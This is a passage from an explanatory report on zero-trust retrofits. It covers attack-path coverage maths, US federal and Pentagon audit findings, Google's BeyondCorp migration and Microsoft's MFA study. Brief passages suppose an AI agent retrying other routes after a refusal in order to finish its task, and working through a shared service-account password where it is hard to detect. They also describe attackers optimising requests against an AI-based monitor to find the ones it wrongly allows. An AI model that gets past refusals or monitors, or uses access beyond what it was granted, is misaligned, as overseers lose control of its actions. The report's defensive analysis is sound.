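Hubs can raise the threshold sharply. If k is the number of links a machine has, the general formula is 1 − ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), where ⟨k⟩ is the average of k across all machines and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of k². Squaring gives hubs much more weight. In a very large network where 99% of machines have 10 links and 1% have 1,000, the average is still about 20, but the threshold is 99.8%, because an intruder who follows links at random soon reaches a hub. If the owner isolates the hubs first, the threshold for the remaining links drops to about 78%.

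Callaway, Newman and colleagues, in *Network robustness and fragility*, calculated similar effects from removing whole machines. One network with hubs could lose over 80% of its machines at random and keep a large connected part. In another, removing the best-connected 1% of machines was enough to break up the network. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, treated this sensitivity as a weakness because they had in mind an attacker trying to break up the internet. Here, the defender wants to break up the network that an intruder could use.

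The contrast between networks with and without hubs is smaller in practice than in theory. For one type of network with hubs, the theory for infinitely large networks gives a threshold of 100% of links. When Magnien and colleagues simulated such networks with 100,000 machines, the threshold was 90%, compared with 60% for networks with the same average number of links but no hubs.

### Random errors and deliberate searches

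An agent that makes a random error, such as sending a request to the wrong system, tries one route. If coverage (c) is 99% by route, the chance this route is open is 1%. Someone looking for an open route can try another after each refusal. The chance of finding one within m different routes is 1 − cᵐ, which is about 10% after ten routes, 50% after 69 and 87% after all 200. So the same controls stop 99% of random errors but mostly delay a thorough search.

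Enough random errors can have much the same effect as a search for an open route. An agent that makes 100 independent errors has a 63% chance of hitting an open route at least once, and a fast agent could make that many in a short time. An agent might also try another route after a refusal just to finish its task. Later sections use incidents and tests to examine whether agents do this.

An attacker can also defeat a control that is present by searching for requests it wrongly allows. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) consider a monitor that uses an AI model and correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests. An attacker can use optimisation techniques to look for the other 1%. An auditor would count a route with this monitor as covered, but a patient attacker may still get through.

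Organisations often have at least one ordinary account with a path to something critical. The company behind BloodHound Enterprise, which maps attack paths, reports in The CyberWire's *From Access to Attack Paths* that this was true of every customer. The company profits from this message, and its customers are not a random sample, but the claim is plausible given how many arrows a large organisation's graph contains.

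### Independence, value and detection

Open routes are rarely independent, because many share a cause. Suppose the 200 routes depend on ten service accounts, with 20 routes each, and each account's routes are either all covered or all open. Coverage is still 99%, and the average number of open routes is still two. But the chance that any route is open falls from 87% to about 10%, and when one is open, at least 20 are.

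Coverage is also likely to be lower on old systems. If 180 modern routes have 99.9% coverage and 20 old ones have 91%, overall coverage is still 99% and the chance of an open route is still about 87%. But about nine in ten open routes will be on the old systems, which at the insurer include claims and payments.

The formula gives a route to the canteen menu the same weight as a route to the mainframe. An owner can fix this by counting only the routes that lead to something important, but it isn't always obvious which ones do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions can be harmless separately and risky together. For example, an agent may have no access to sensitive data but be able to approve somebody else's access.

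The figures for a search also hold only if nobody notices the failed attempts. Suppose each refusal carries a 5% chance that staff notice and shut the searcher out. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of success and a 4.95% chance of discovery, and otherwise the searcher tries again. The chance of succeeding before being discovered is 1/(1 + 4.95), or about 17%, instead of 87%. If the chance of discovery per refusal is only 1%, the chance of success is still only about 49%. A control that raises an alarm therefore gives some protection to the routes it doesn't cover.

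Detection may also deter some attackers. When Varian adds an attacker to his model, the attacker gives up if his ratio of cost to gain is higher than the defender's. But none of this helps much against somebody who already knows the way in, such as a former administrator who remembers the maintenance line and gets through on the first attempt.

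## Audits of the US government's zero trust and logging mandates

Calculating a safeguard's coverage requires a list of everything it should cover. Owners of old systems often lack that list, and compiling it can take much of the time spent on a retrofit. Some of the best evidence of this comes from the US government, which ordered its civilian agencies to adopt zero trust by a fixed date and whose auditors publish their findings.

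### From the 2021 order to the 2024 deadline

In December 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had entered several federal departments through a doctored update to network software from SolarWinds. The following May, President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that required agencies to plan a move to zero trust. In January 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, turned the order into a list of tasks in memorandum M-22-09, the *Federal Zero Trust Strategy*. Agencies had until 30 September 2024, the end of the fiscal year, to finish them.

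Agencies had to manage staff accounts centrally, require logins that resist phishing (many staff already had smart cards), keep a reliable inventory of devices and encrypt traffic inside their networks. Each agency also had to make at least one internal system safe to use over the public internet, without the VPN that staff normally use from home. Requiring only one system per agency made this a trial, and most of the old applications could stay where they were.

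An agency could complete every task in M-22-09 and still be far from zero trust. GAO also found no widely accepted definition of a fully functional zero trust architecture, so it's unclear what finishing would mean. Nextgov's *GAO Highlights Interoperability Challenges With Zero Trust* (2022) reports GAO's warning that the change would be particularly difficult for long-established organisations because the products they need don't always work together. For example, a gateway may need one product to identify the user and another to check the laptop. If the gateway can't read the result of the laptop check, it has to refuse everybody or skip the check.

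### Civilian agencies in August 2026

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 18 November, compares the zero trust plans of 22 large civilian agencies with selected guidance from OMB and NIST. Nearly all the agencies had a plan, but by August 2026, almost two years after the deadline, only five had addressed all the selected guidance.

GAO audited agencies' planning for zero trust. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) gives a useful account of the details, but its headline describes planning as adoption. The five are the Departments of Transportation, Labor and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration. One of them could have a thorough plan but fewer working controls than an agency with poor paperwork among the other 17. GAO notes that agencies are still implementing zero trust in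 their systems, whatever the state of their plans.

The Department of Health and Human Services shows how hard the count is to interpret. It is a federation of large agencies, and its officials told GAO that they track progress in each one instead of writing a central plan. The first of GAO's six recommendations to the department was to write one. That recommendation is reasonable, because systems that several agencies share may otherwise be left out of every plan. But we can't infer from the lack of a central plan how many of the department's systems check each request.

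OMB wants agencies to document the current zero trust maturity of all their high-value assets and high-impact systems. They use a scale from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that runs from a traditional design to an "optimal" one. According to Bracken, 13 agencies had done this fully, six partly and three not at all.

An agency passes this test by recording where each system is on the scale, even if every system is at the bottom. Nine of the 22 agencies hadn't finished recording this more than five years after the executive order. One was the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. GAO is concerned that leaders who don't know the state of their important systems can't plan the money and staff needed to improve them.

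GAO made 40 recommendations to the 17 agencies. Several are about identifying "actors", meaning whoever or whatever requests access. NIST's zero trust guidance counts service accounts as actors as well as people, and an AI agent would be another kind. GAO told the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services to fully cover identifying actors in their plans. Health and Human Services also had to cover identifying its assets. These departments may have partial lists of actors, but it is hard to write a rule about who can use a system while some of its users are unknown.

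Agencies gave GAO many reasons for the gaps, including shortages of staff and money. Thirteen of the 17 agreed with the recommendations and four took no position. The South Australian auditors found that similar shortages delay the replacement of old systems, so the agencies with the most old technology may also have the fewest people free to list it.

### Counting what is on the network

OMB expected agencies to build their device inventories through an existing programme called Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM). CISA runs it and supplies agencies with tools that scan their networks, identify devices and software, and check for known weaknesses. The results go to a dashboard at each agency, and a summary goes to a federal dashboard.

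Old networks make it difficult to count machines by scanning. A scanner misses a machine that is switched off or behind a firewall that blocks the scan. Engineers may exclude industrial controllers from the scan because some old ones crash when they receive unexpected traffic. A laptop can also appear twice, once on the wired network and once on the wireless one, unless the tool has a stable way to recognise it.

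In 2020, GAO examined the programme at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. It found that the contractors who installed the tools had not always provided unique identifying information for each device, so the tools couldn't count the hardware accurately. Officials at the three agencies nevertheless said that the programme had improved their awareness of what was on their networks. GAO reported in June 2025 that the programme still had problems with the quality of its data.

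Such errors can make coverage look better than it is. Suppose an agency knows of 10,000 devices and has put a control on 9,500 of them. It reports that 95% of its devices are covered. If it also has 1,000 devices that it doesn't know about, and none has the control, the true figure is 9,500 out of 11,000, or about 86%. There are then 1,500 uncovered devices instead of 500, and two-thirds of them aren't on any list of work to do.

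When an agency finds devices missing from its inventory, its reported coverage falls even though the network is no less safe. A manager with a percentage target therefore has some reason not to look too hard for them. An auditor who sees coverage drop from 95% to 86% should ask whether the agency removed controls or improved its inventory before treating the drop as a failure.

An incomplete inventory can also delay the whole project. The owner can't put a gateway in front of a system without knowing which programs use it, and can't estimate the cost without knowing how many systems there are. The network will change before anybody completes the list, so it is better to begin with the important systems and keep searching for the rest.

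### The event-logging mandate

A scan produces a list of machines, but agencies need logs to see which accounts use them and what for. During the SolarWinds investigations, some agencies lacked the logs to work out what the intruders had done. In August 2021 OMB issued memorandum M-21-31, which requires agencies to collect many kinds of log, keep them searchable for 12 months and store them for another 18 months.

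OMB set four logging tiers, from "not effective" to "advanced", and gave agencies two years to reach the top one. GAO reported in December 2023 that, as the deadline arrived that August, three of the 23 agencies it checked were at the top tier and 17 were still at the bottom. Agencies described staff shortages and technical difficulties with logging.

The tiers can hide partial progress. An agency stays at the bottom until it meets all the requirements that OMB ranks as most critical, so the 17 agencies could include some that collected almost every important log and some that collected very few. The count is also more than three years old, so it is a poor guide to federal logging today. But it is good evidence that two years was too short for most agencies to finish this kind of retrofit.

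Logs and inventories are most useful together because each can reveal errors in the other. If a machine appears in the login records but not in the inventory, the inventory is incomplete. If a listed server sends no logs, it may be switched off or running without monitoring.

Long log retention is especially important for old systems. Suppose the fictional insurer wants to change the password of its shared service account and searches the last 30 days of logs for programs that use the account. It will find the website and the nightly reports, but probably not a quarterly job that produces figures for the regulator. Twelve months of logs would show that job about four times. Because the database logs only the account's name, the insurer would also need records of which machine each connection came from.

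The same problem would make an AI agent hard to find. If an employee gives an agent the service account's password, no new account appears in the directory. The agent might show up only as an existing account connecting from an unfamiliar machine, and to notice that, someone would have to know which machines normally use the account.

### The Defense Department's 2027 target

The Defense Department has a separate programme with a later deadline. In December 2021 Congress ordered it to develop a zero trust strategy and policies within 270 days. The strategy came out in October 2022. It requires the department's components, which include the armed services and many support agencies, to reach a "target level" by 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027. The target level is a set of 91 activities that the department treats as the minimum.

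In February 2025, Colonel Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the Pentagon's zero trust office, said the department was 14% of the way to making all its enterprise networks compliant (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance*). He linked the figure to areas where the department could stop an intruder moving through the network, but didn't explain how his office had calculated it.

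At its average pace so far, the department would miss the deadline. It had covered 14 points in the 28 months since the strategy, or half a point a month. Covering the other 86 in the roughly 31 months left would take 2.8 points a month, between five and six times the earlier pace. This comparison isn't a forecast, because a large retrofit may well start slowly and speed up once shared tools are ready. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the department's networks, is building such a set of tools, called Thunderdome. By January 2025 it covered 85 of the 91 activities, and components that adopt it could make a lot of progress at once.

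Kipe named two missing pieces: tools for managing identities and access, and automatic labelling of data by sensitivity. He expected both by the end of that fiscal year, in September 2025. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, reports that in November 2026 DISA was looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity system, which DISA calls the "critical first layer" of its zero trust design. Asking for a prototype 11 months before the deadline suggests that this part is behind schedule, although the department already checks identities in other ways and the prototype may be meant to improve on existing tools.

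### Plans that waited for somebody else's list

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) checked 11 of the 45 component plans for the elements that Congress required, such as a schedule, costs, measures of progress and requests for exceptions. Seven were complete and on time. Eleven plans are too few to give a reliable rate for all 45, but the audit gives more detail on why the other four fell behind.

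- The Defense Media Activity, which runs the department's news and broadcasting services, left out its schedule, purchases, measures and funding needs. Its chief information officer said it did not have full visibility of its own computer assets and was still working with DISA to identify them.
- The Defense Finance and Accounting Service was waiting for DISA to decide what Thunderdome would offer.
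- The National Guard Bureau handed in an incomplete plan 107 days late. Its officials had believed that the Army and Air Force plans would include its systems, because those systems are on Army and Air Force networks.
- The Defense Legal Services Agency submitted nothing. It needed information from DISA, which hosts its main systems.

Only the first of these is an ordinary inventory problem. In the other three cases, a component depended on another organisation's network or tools, but its plans did not cover them. Private companies face the same problem when a vendor hosts an application. The insurer might expect the vendor to control what an agent does there, while the vendor expects the insurer to restrict the agent's login.

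The Inspector General recommended that the National Guard Bureau coordinate with the Army and Air Force. The bureau agreed, but the auditors judged that its proposed steps would not achieve this and left the recommendation unresolved.

GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) reviewed 24 of the department's business computing programmes and found that four had no plan for meeting the 2027 deadline and two had no strategy for reducing cybersecurity threats.

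### Industrial equipment and weapons

Congress also wanted zero trust policies for industrial equipment, infrastructure and weapon systems. These were due with the strategy in September 2022, but the Inspector General found them unfinished in November 2024. In response to the audit, the department promised policies for industrial equipment by December 2025 and for infrastructure and weapons by December 2026, more than four years after the original deadline. The equipment itself will still need work after the policies are finished.

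Part of the delay comes from what the equipment does. Zero trust repeats its checks while a system is in use, and the head of the zero trust office told the auditors that on a weapon the checks could delay the release of a munition and cause a mission to fail. A one-second delay matters very little in a payroll system. Shutting off access at the wrong moment could also do harm on industrial equipment, which includes the ventilation that keeps operating rooms sterile in military hospitals.

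The director also said it would be hard to find solutions for three kinds of technology while the office was still trying to define zero trust. That is a fair reason to start with ordinary office networks. The Inspector General accepted that the work was complex but pointed out that the equipment left for later gives attackers many openings, partly because some of it is old or lacks security updates. Starting with office networks is easiest for the engineers, but it leaves some of the most dangerous systems until last.

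By late 2026 the 2027 target still stood. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports a November speech by Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs DISA. Stanton said that configuring the firewalls, enforcement points and network divisions in a zero trust system is "non-trivial", and that handing one to a military command without training its staff would not work. He also wants to automate network changes, partly with AI agents, but warned that this won't be possible unless the department simplifies and standardizes its systems. If a network's dependencies are unknown, an automatic change to one part may break another.

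Bernstein (2026) reports in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that in early December defence leaders were working to secure legacy hardware and turning their attention to weapons and industrial equipment. They had less than ten months left to bring the rest of the department to its target level.

### From a plan to a prevented attack

Audits of plans help answer questions about timing because they record when an order was issued, when an agency was due to finish, and the state of its documents at the time of the audit. Their findings about unfinished lists and missing schedules are fairly reliable, since agencies have some reason to present themselves well and an outside auditor can ask for the inventory that a plan mentions.

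Some auditors also examine the systems themselves. When GAO reviewed the Secret Service's move to zero trust, it compared the agency's plans with OMB's requirements, interviewed officials and examined configuration settings. Settings are better evidence than plans because they show that someone has turned the control on. To find out whether there is another way in that avoids the control, however, auditors would have to look for one.

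Finding out whether zero trust prevented any attacks is even harder. An agency with better controls and logs may report more incidents because it detects more of them. Attackers also choose their targets, so a department that holds military secrets could have stronger controls than a small regulator and still suffer more breaches. A fair test would compare similar systems with and without the controls over the same period, but neither GAO nor the Inspector General set out to make that comparison.

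Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, describes a reported data breach at Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud-computing platform, and cites experts who say zero trust keeps changing and has no final state. The breach alone doesn't prove that the programme has failed or that the department should speed it up. The intruders may have used a route that the new controls didn't cover, or the controls may have prevented something worse. To tell which, an investigator would have to establish how the intruders got in, which checks they met and where they stopped.

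## Google's account of removing trust from its office network

Google began rethinking its trusted office network in 2011, ten years before the US government told its agencies to plan a move to zero trust. Its engineers have published a series of articles about the project, called BeyondCorp. A 2017 article describes how they moved most of the staff. A 2023 article covers the remaining employees, who needed a disproportionate amount of work and whose numbers had at one stage been growing.

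Before BeyondCorp, anyone working outside a Google office had to join its network through a VPN, an encrypted connection into it, to use internal services. Google wanted to make the VPN unnecessary by adopting what is now called zero trust. The published dates give an outline of how long this took:

- 2011: Google concluded that the old design was a problem, as Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019) recount in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*.
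- 2013: Two of its engineers described the project at a conference (Monsch and Wagener (2013), in *Enterprise Architecture Beyond the Perimeter*).
- December 2014: Google had moved large groups of users, and most kinds of work could be done on the new design, according to Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*.
- May 2015: Google had moved more than 90% of its corporate applications, a count that doesn't include computers (SiliconANGLE's *Google's cloud shift will pave the way for others* (2015)).
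- Summer 2017: Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, reported that most computers had moved and that the new network was now the default.
- 2020 and 2021: With its offices closed, Google moved many of the remaining users to a VPN as a stopgap.
- June 2023: Some of them were still on it, according to Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues (2023), in *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust*.

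### A list of devices, and a certificate for each

To check devices, Google needed a reliable list of them, and it had the same trouble as the federal agencies. Working out how many devices the company had at any given time was a two-year problem for Monsch, and the records needed "gory" cleaning (iTnews' *Google's plan to kill the corporate network*). One difficulty was that different databases identified the same laptop differently. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a laptop identified by its serial number in the asset register, by its hard drive's serial number in the encryption system, and by its network card's address on the network. The engineers had to reconcile more than 15 sources, and technicians introduced new errors when they moved parts between machines during repairs.

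Errors in an inventory become more serious once it controls access. A typing mistake could lock somebody out, and Osborn and colleagues warn that bad records for a tiny fraction of devices could stop hundreds or even thousands of people from working. Because errors mattered more, the data also improved, and by 2016 they were the most accurate Google had ever had.

Google gave each computer on the list a certificate, a cryptographic credential that proves which computer is connecting. It stored the certificate in a protected chip or a similarly secure place to make it hard for an intruder to copy to another machine.

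### A new network beside the old one

Google then began using the 802.1x standard to control how computers join the office network. Each computer presents its certificate before it gets a connection, and a central server assigns it to a part of the network. At first this server copied the existing assignments. It ran in observe-only mode, comparing its assignments with the old ones, and the engineers switched it on when there were few enough differences.

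Google built a second office network in its final, restricted form and moved computers to it as they became ready. On the new network, a computer could reach the internet and a few basic services, but it had to go through a gateway to use internal applications. Google chose this approach over blocking direct access to one server after another on the old network because the blocks would have been hard to coordinate and more likely to interrupt people's work.

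This approach helps with a retrofit because engineers can test the finished rules on a small group, move one person back if something breaks, and count coverage by device fairly easily. But the old network keeps granting ambient access until the last user leaves. When half the computers have moved, an intruder who takes over one of the others can still reach everything they could have reached before.

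### The access proxy

The main gateway is the access proxy, which stands in front of internal web applications. Ward and Beyer describe what happens when an engineer opens a tool for reviewing program code:

1. The request goes to the proxy, and the laptop presents its certificate.
2. The proxy doesn't recognise the engineer, so it redirects the browser to Google's login system.
3. The engineer logs in with two proofs of identity and returns to the proxy with a short-lived token.
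4. The proxy checks that this person is an engineer, that Google manages the laptop, and that both have a high enough trust level. A laptop without recent security updates might get a lower level.
5. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the request to the tool. It makes the same checks on every later request.

The proxy is on the public internet, so the process is the same in a café as in the office.

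Because one proxy enforced access rules for so many applications, Google could also change a rule for all of them at once. Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016) report in *BeyondCorp Part III* that after a security flaw was found in plugins shipped with Chrome, Google took only 30 minutes to start redirecting everyone with an outdated version to update instructions. They found the proxy less suitable for detailed rules, such as whether a particular user may change a particular record, and left those to the applications. An old application with no such rules would therefore get only the proxy's broad check.

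### Recording first and blocking later

Google used observe-only mode on a large scale to find out what the new network would break. It sampled traffic from its network equipment and installed a simulator on users' computers to check their traffic against the new network's rules. In logging mode, the simulator let forbidden traffic through and recorded the source and destination, so the engineers knew which user would have a problem and which service would cause it. In enforcement mode, it blocked that traffic even though the computer was still on the old network.

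Ward and Beyer report that the engineers looked for computers on which the new rules would have allowed more than 99.9% of traffic over 30 days. The engineers turned on enforcement where the figure was above 99.99%, and users could switch back to logging if they needed to. After 30 days of successful enforcement, a computer was normally ready to move.

These limits are strict. If Google counted connections, a computer that made 100,000 in a month would have been allowed fewer than ten that the new network would refuse. But a job that runs once a quarter would still fall outside two consecutive 30-day periods about a third of the time.

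Google put the final enforcement in its network equipment because somebody who controls a computer can tamper with a simulator running on it. During the trial, though, switching the simulator on and off was much easier than reassigning a computer to another network. Peck and colleagues say they would not have had the confidence to move people nearly as fast without the simulator.

Osborn and colleagues found from the logs that some services Google had supposedly shut down were still running for no clear purpose. Other findings led to large projects. Google's shared file servers used protocols without strong enough encryption and login checks, so the company moved people's home folders to their own disks, with a backup in the cloud, and replaced much of the remaining use with Google Drive. Some computer-aided design programs depended so heavily on the file servers that they needed special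 solutions.

### Years of preparation, then half the computers in a year

Peck and colleagues write that the network login layer took years to deploy fully. Google needed several more years before it could use its inventory to decide which network each computer should join. But once the web applications were behind the proxy, an automatic process analysed computers and moved the ones that were ready. Within a year, it had moved over half of the computers.

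For much of the project, the number of computers moved would have been a poor measure of progress, because most of the early work went into certificates, inventories and network equipment. These protected little by themselves but made the later moves quick. The Pentagon may have done similar groundwork that its 14% figure doesn't reflect.

The move seems to have caused little disruption. By 2017, BeyondCorp accounted for 0.3% of the issues that Google's technical support handled, down from 0.8% at first. Peck and colleagues also report 30% fewer support issues than for comparable internal changes. Google had trained local technicians in advance and let people with urgent work postpone their move.

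### Moving everyone by default

The flaw in the cautious method was that new dependencies on the old network appeared while the engineers were removing existing ones. New computers started out on that network because nobody had analysed their traffic yet. People still on it could also keep using applications that needed its privileges, or build new ones.

After fixing the most common problems, the engineers stopped requiring evidence that a user would succeed on the new network before moving them. Instead, they assigned every computer to it, site by site, and dealt with the failures. They made exceptions for people whose jobs depended on applications that didn't work there yet.

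The difference matters most for users nobody has studied. The first rule leaves them on the old network indefinitely, while the second moves them unless someone gives a reason not to. The drawback of the second rule is that some people discover a dependency only when it stops working. That is probably acceptable for a designer's drawing program if support staff can restore access quickly, but much less so for a hospital's ventilation controls.

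### The work that did not fit

As early as 2014, Ward and Beyer expected the migration to end with a long tail of many small, awkward cases. In their abstract, Gonçalves and colleagues describe this tail as the last 20% of the migration. It included financial operations and physical security, so Google could not simply switch it off.

Much of the difficulty came from other companies' software. Some programs used HTTPS but could not easily be configured to present a certificate to the proxy. Others used different protocols and needed direct connections to many servers. A few accepted connections only from a list of approved network addresses, which is the kind of trust that BeyondCorp was meant to remove. Some of these programs had many users but no official support within Google, and had worked only because the old network gave everyone broad access.

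Google made exceptions in the new network for three other uses because they were so widespread. Any company computer could connect directly to printers. Staff could log in directly to servers through SSH, a protocol for controlling a computer with typed commands, because some work needed more bandwidth. Computers could also reach IRC, an old chat system that engineers used in emergencies.

| What did not fit | How Google eventually handled it |
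|---|---|
| Programs that could not present a certificate | A small program on the user's computer adds the credentials to each request |
| Programs that needed direct, non-web connections | A restricted VPN lets each user reach only a set list of servers |
| Printers | An outside cloud service handles printing over HTTPS |
| Direct server logins | Users connect through a separate proxy built for SSH |
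| Emergency chat | Google moved the chat servers behind the access proxy and admits only trusted machines |

### Exceptions that grew

Google had too many employees to approve each exception by hand, so full-time staff could let themselves stay on the old network by choosing from a list of work known to be incompatible with the new one. Temporary workers and vendors had to ask a manager. Support teams could request new categories as other incompatible work appeared. The resulting groups of users with exceptions ranged from dozens to thousands.

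The holes in the network were harder to manage because they applied to everybody. Engineers could contact the user who had a personal exception, but they often could not find one executive responsible for a hole that the whole company used. Gonçalves and colleagues write that the holes lasted much longer than Google had expected.

The project's early success made this worse. Once most people had moved, managers lost interest in moving the rest, and solutions for the long tail were underfunded. Google also shut down the analysis pipeline its engineers had used to learn how people worked. The number of users with exceptions kept growing, while the BeyondCorp team understood less and less about what those users needed. Without traffic data, a list of exceptions shows who may stay on the old network, but not whether they still have a reason to.

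The earlier articles were more reassuring. In 2016, Osborn and colleagues wrote that software enforced an owner and an expiry date for every exception. In 2017, Peck and colleagues wrote that Google opened temporary holes only for services with a concrete plan to replace them. Yet the 2023 article lists expiry dates and support teams for exceptions among the lessons learned, and the holes had lasted far longer than planned. The accounts may concern different kinds of exception, since the 2016 rule was aimed at service owners and the later problem was largely with users. Either way, the overall number of exceptions grew despite a rule that they must expire.

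### Owners, deadlines and a temporary VPN

The old network existed only inside Google's offices, so when the pandemic closed them, people with exceptions needed another way to work. Some could control their office computers from home, but many teams turned to the company's VPN, which was familiar and available worldwide. Google then withdrew these users' access to the old network on condition that they kept using the VPN when they returned to the office.

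This was a compromise, because the VPN still granted access based on a network connection, but it was an improvement. The VPN had rules about what traffic it allowed, each necessary connection had a known owner, and people could no longer come to depend on the old network by accident. The compromise also let Google's engineers move one group at a time to the restricted VPN.

Google formed a migration team of security engineers, support staff and project managers. They looked for the support team responsible for each group of users, learned how the group worked and tested a replacement with people who knew the job. They then gave users a date and instructions, and moved them over gradually. Anybody could opt out for a limited time but had to explain what didn't work and, if possible, name someone who supported it. The opt-outs led the engineers to other forgotten uses, which they called the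 "long tail of the long tail".

Some large groups relied on software that no team supported. Google set deadlines months ahead and gave these groups a formal way to take the problem to senior managers, who could assign a team to it or end the work. Gonçalves and colleagues insist that waiting for teams to modernise by themselves does not work. They recommend that exceptions expire unless somebody renews them, and that unused ones expire automatically where logs can identify them.

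By June 2023, Google had closed the three holes and moved staff off the privileged office network. Some specialised uses remained on the ordinary VPN. Google planned to move them later but did not publish how many there were. It also did not expect to remove every trusted network, having written in 2019 that it would probably always need some privileged access to maintain the network and to get in during an outage. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, July 2026) called the internal adoption a success and announced a successor that checks individual actions by people and AI agents, but did not say how many of the specialised uses were still on the VPN.

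### How typical Google is

Twelve years passed between Google's first rethink and its last published account, even though the company had unusual advantages. It had written most of its internal applications for the web and hosted them on standard central systems. It also had a good inventory of those services, although it struggled to count its laptops. Moving an application behind the proxy often required only a change to its entry in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Google had the engineers to build its own proxy, simulator and restricted VPN. Its executives approved the project without much of a business plan or cost-benefit analysis, according to Desai Tech Solutions' *How Google reinvented security and eliminated the need for firewalls* (2017).

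The account also comes from people who worked on the project, at a company that now sells products based on it. Peck and colleagues base their claim that productivity gains easily outweighed the costs on what they call rough estimates, and the migration articles don't measure how many attacks BeyondCorp prevented. Read alone, the 2017 article might suggest that the hard part was over. The 2023 article is more convincing on what went wrong, because there was little to gain by admitting that exceptions grew and funding dried up.

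Google's account is unusually full, though detailed accounts from companies with older systems would be a better guide. *TrustZero* (2025), which proposes its own zero trust design, describes BeyondCorp as one of the few practical examples. The closest comparison is *SD-Access* (2020), by engineers who had deployed a different kind of company network. They found some business requirements hard to meet with BeyondCorp alone and reported that insecure devices were still common on company networks, despite efforts to keep them healthy. They were promoting their own design as a complement to BeyondCorp, and they didn't publish a dated account of a migration to compare with Google's. InfoQ (2026) reports that Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design-software company Canva, likes the goals of Google's new system but is sceptical about how quickly ordinary companies can put them into practice.

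For the fictional insurer, the proportions would be almost the reverse of Google's. Its email is already a cloud service, but the file server, the claims database and the mainframe depend on the kinds of connection Google found hardest to move. The long tail of Google's migration is therefore a better basis for the insurer's schedule than the year in which Google moved half its computers. BeyondCorp also dealt mainly with people connecting to servers, but the insurer's nightly reports log in to the database from another server with a shared password. They would keep doing so after every employee had moved to a new network.

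## Multi-factor authentication and the old logins it left open

An administrator can require MFA for all staff by changing a setting at the identity provider, which looks like a much smaller job than moving a company off its trusted network. But the insurer's nightly reports, office scanner and mainframe terminals don't log in through the identity provider's web page, so a password alone may still be enough for them.

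### Microsoft's study of commercial accounts

*How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimates how well MFA protects the accounts that employers and institutions give their users. All six researchers worked for Microsoft. They studied active accounts on Microsoft's identity provider, then called Azure Active Directory, that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. If such an account had MFA, the system automatically asked for a second proof of identity. Specialists later reviewed the logs of a sample of the accounts to decide whether an intruder had got in.

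Nobody can review billions of accounts by hand, so the researchers used the benchmark-multiplier method from epidemiology. If a clinic treated 500 users of a drug last year, and a survey suggests that it treats 5% of all users, dividing 500 by 0.05 gives a total of about 10,000 users. The researchers used confirmed compromises in place of the clinic's patients and random samples of accounts in place of the survey.

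| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised accounts the reviewers confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Share of all compromises these represent (estimate) | about 2.6% | about 0.2% |
| All compromised accounts (estimate) | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Compromised share of all accounts (estimate) | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The risk with MFA was therefore 0.78% of the risk without it, a reduction of 99.22%. The paper also reports that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, which is less informative because about 99% of accounts without MFA also stayed secure.

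Much of the estimated benefit comes from the multipliers. The reviewers confirmed about ten times as many compromises without MFA as with it. The researchers then multiplied the count without MFA by about 466 and the count with MFA by 39. If both groups had the same multiplier, the reduction would be about 91%. The reviewers may well have caught a larger share of the compromises on accounts with MFA, but the paper doesn't explain why the shares differ so much.

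A separate test avoids this problem. The researchers took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and found 7,861 that had MFA and that attackers had definitely tried to enter with the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's authenticator app. Since these attackers already had the right password, this is good evidence that the second proof stopped them.

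The overall estimate is weaker evidence of cause and effect because organisations chose whether to turn MFA on, and the ones that did may also have had better passwords or more careful staff. Even so, a tenfold gap in confirmed compromises is hard to explain by careful staff alone.

### Accounts and sessions outside the estimate

The 99.22% reduction applies only to accounts that have MFA. Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts, 95% of them with MFA. At the study's rates, intruders would get into fewer than one of the 9,500 covered accounts over five months, and about five of the other 500. Nearly nine in ten compromises would come from the 5% of accounts without MFA, even if attackers made no effort to look for them.

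The study also doesn't separate people's accounts from service accounts, or web logins from older protocols. An account could have MFA set up and still accept a password alone from an old mail program.

MFA also does little against stolen sessions. After a login, the service gives the browser a token so the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Malware that copies the token can use the session without logging in. The study would include such a theft only if it set off an alert and a reviewer recognised it.

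Microsoft (2025) reports that over 97% of the identity attacks it detected between April and June 2025 were attempts to guess passwords, while token theft by malware made up 2.4%. Most guesses fail, so token theft probably accounts for a larger share of successful break-ins. Microsoft also says that modern MFA still cuts the risk of compromise by more than 99%. That is plausible for an ordinary user's login, but the report also describes attackers turning to applications, services and scripts as users' logins get harder to break.

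### How many users have MFA

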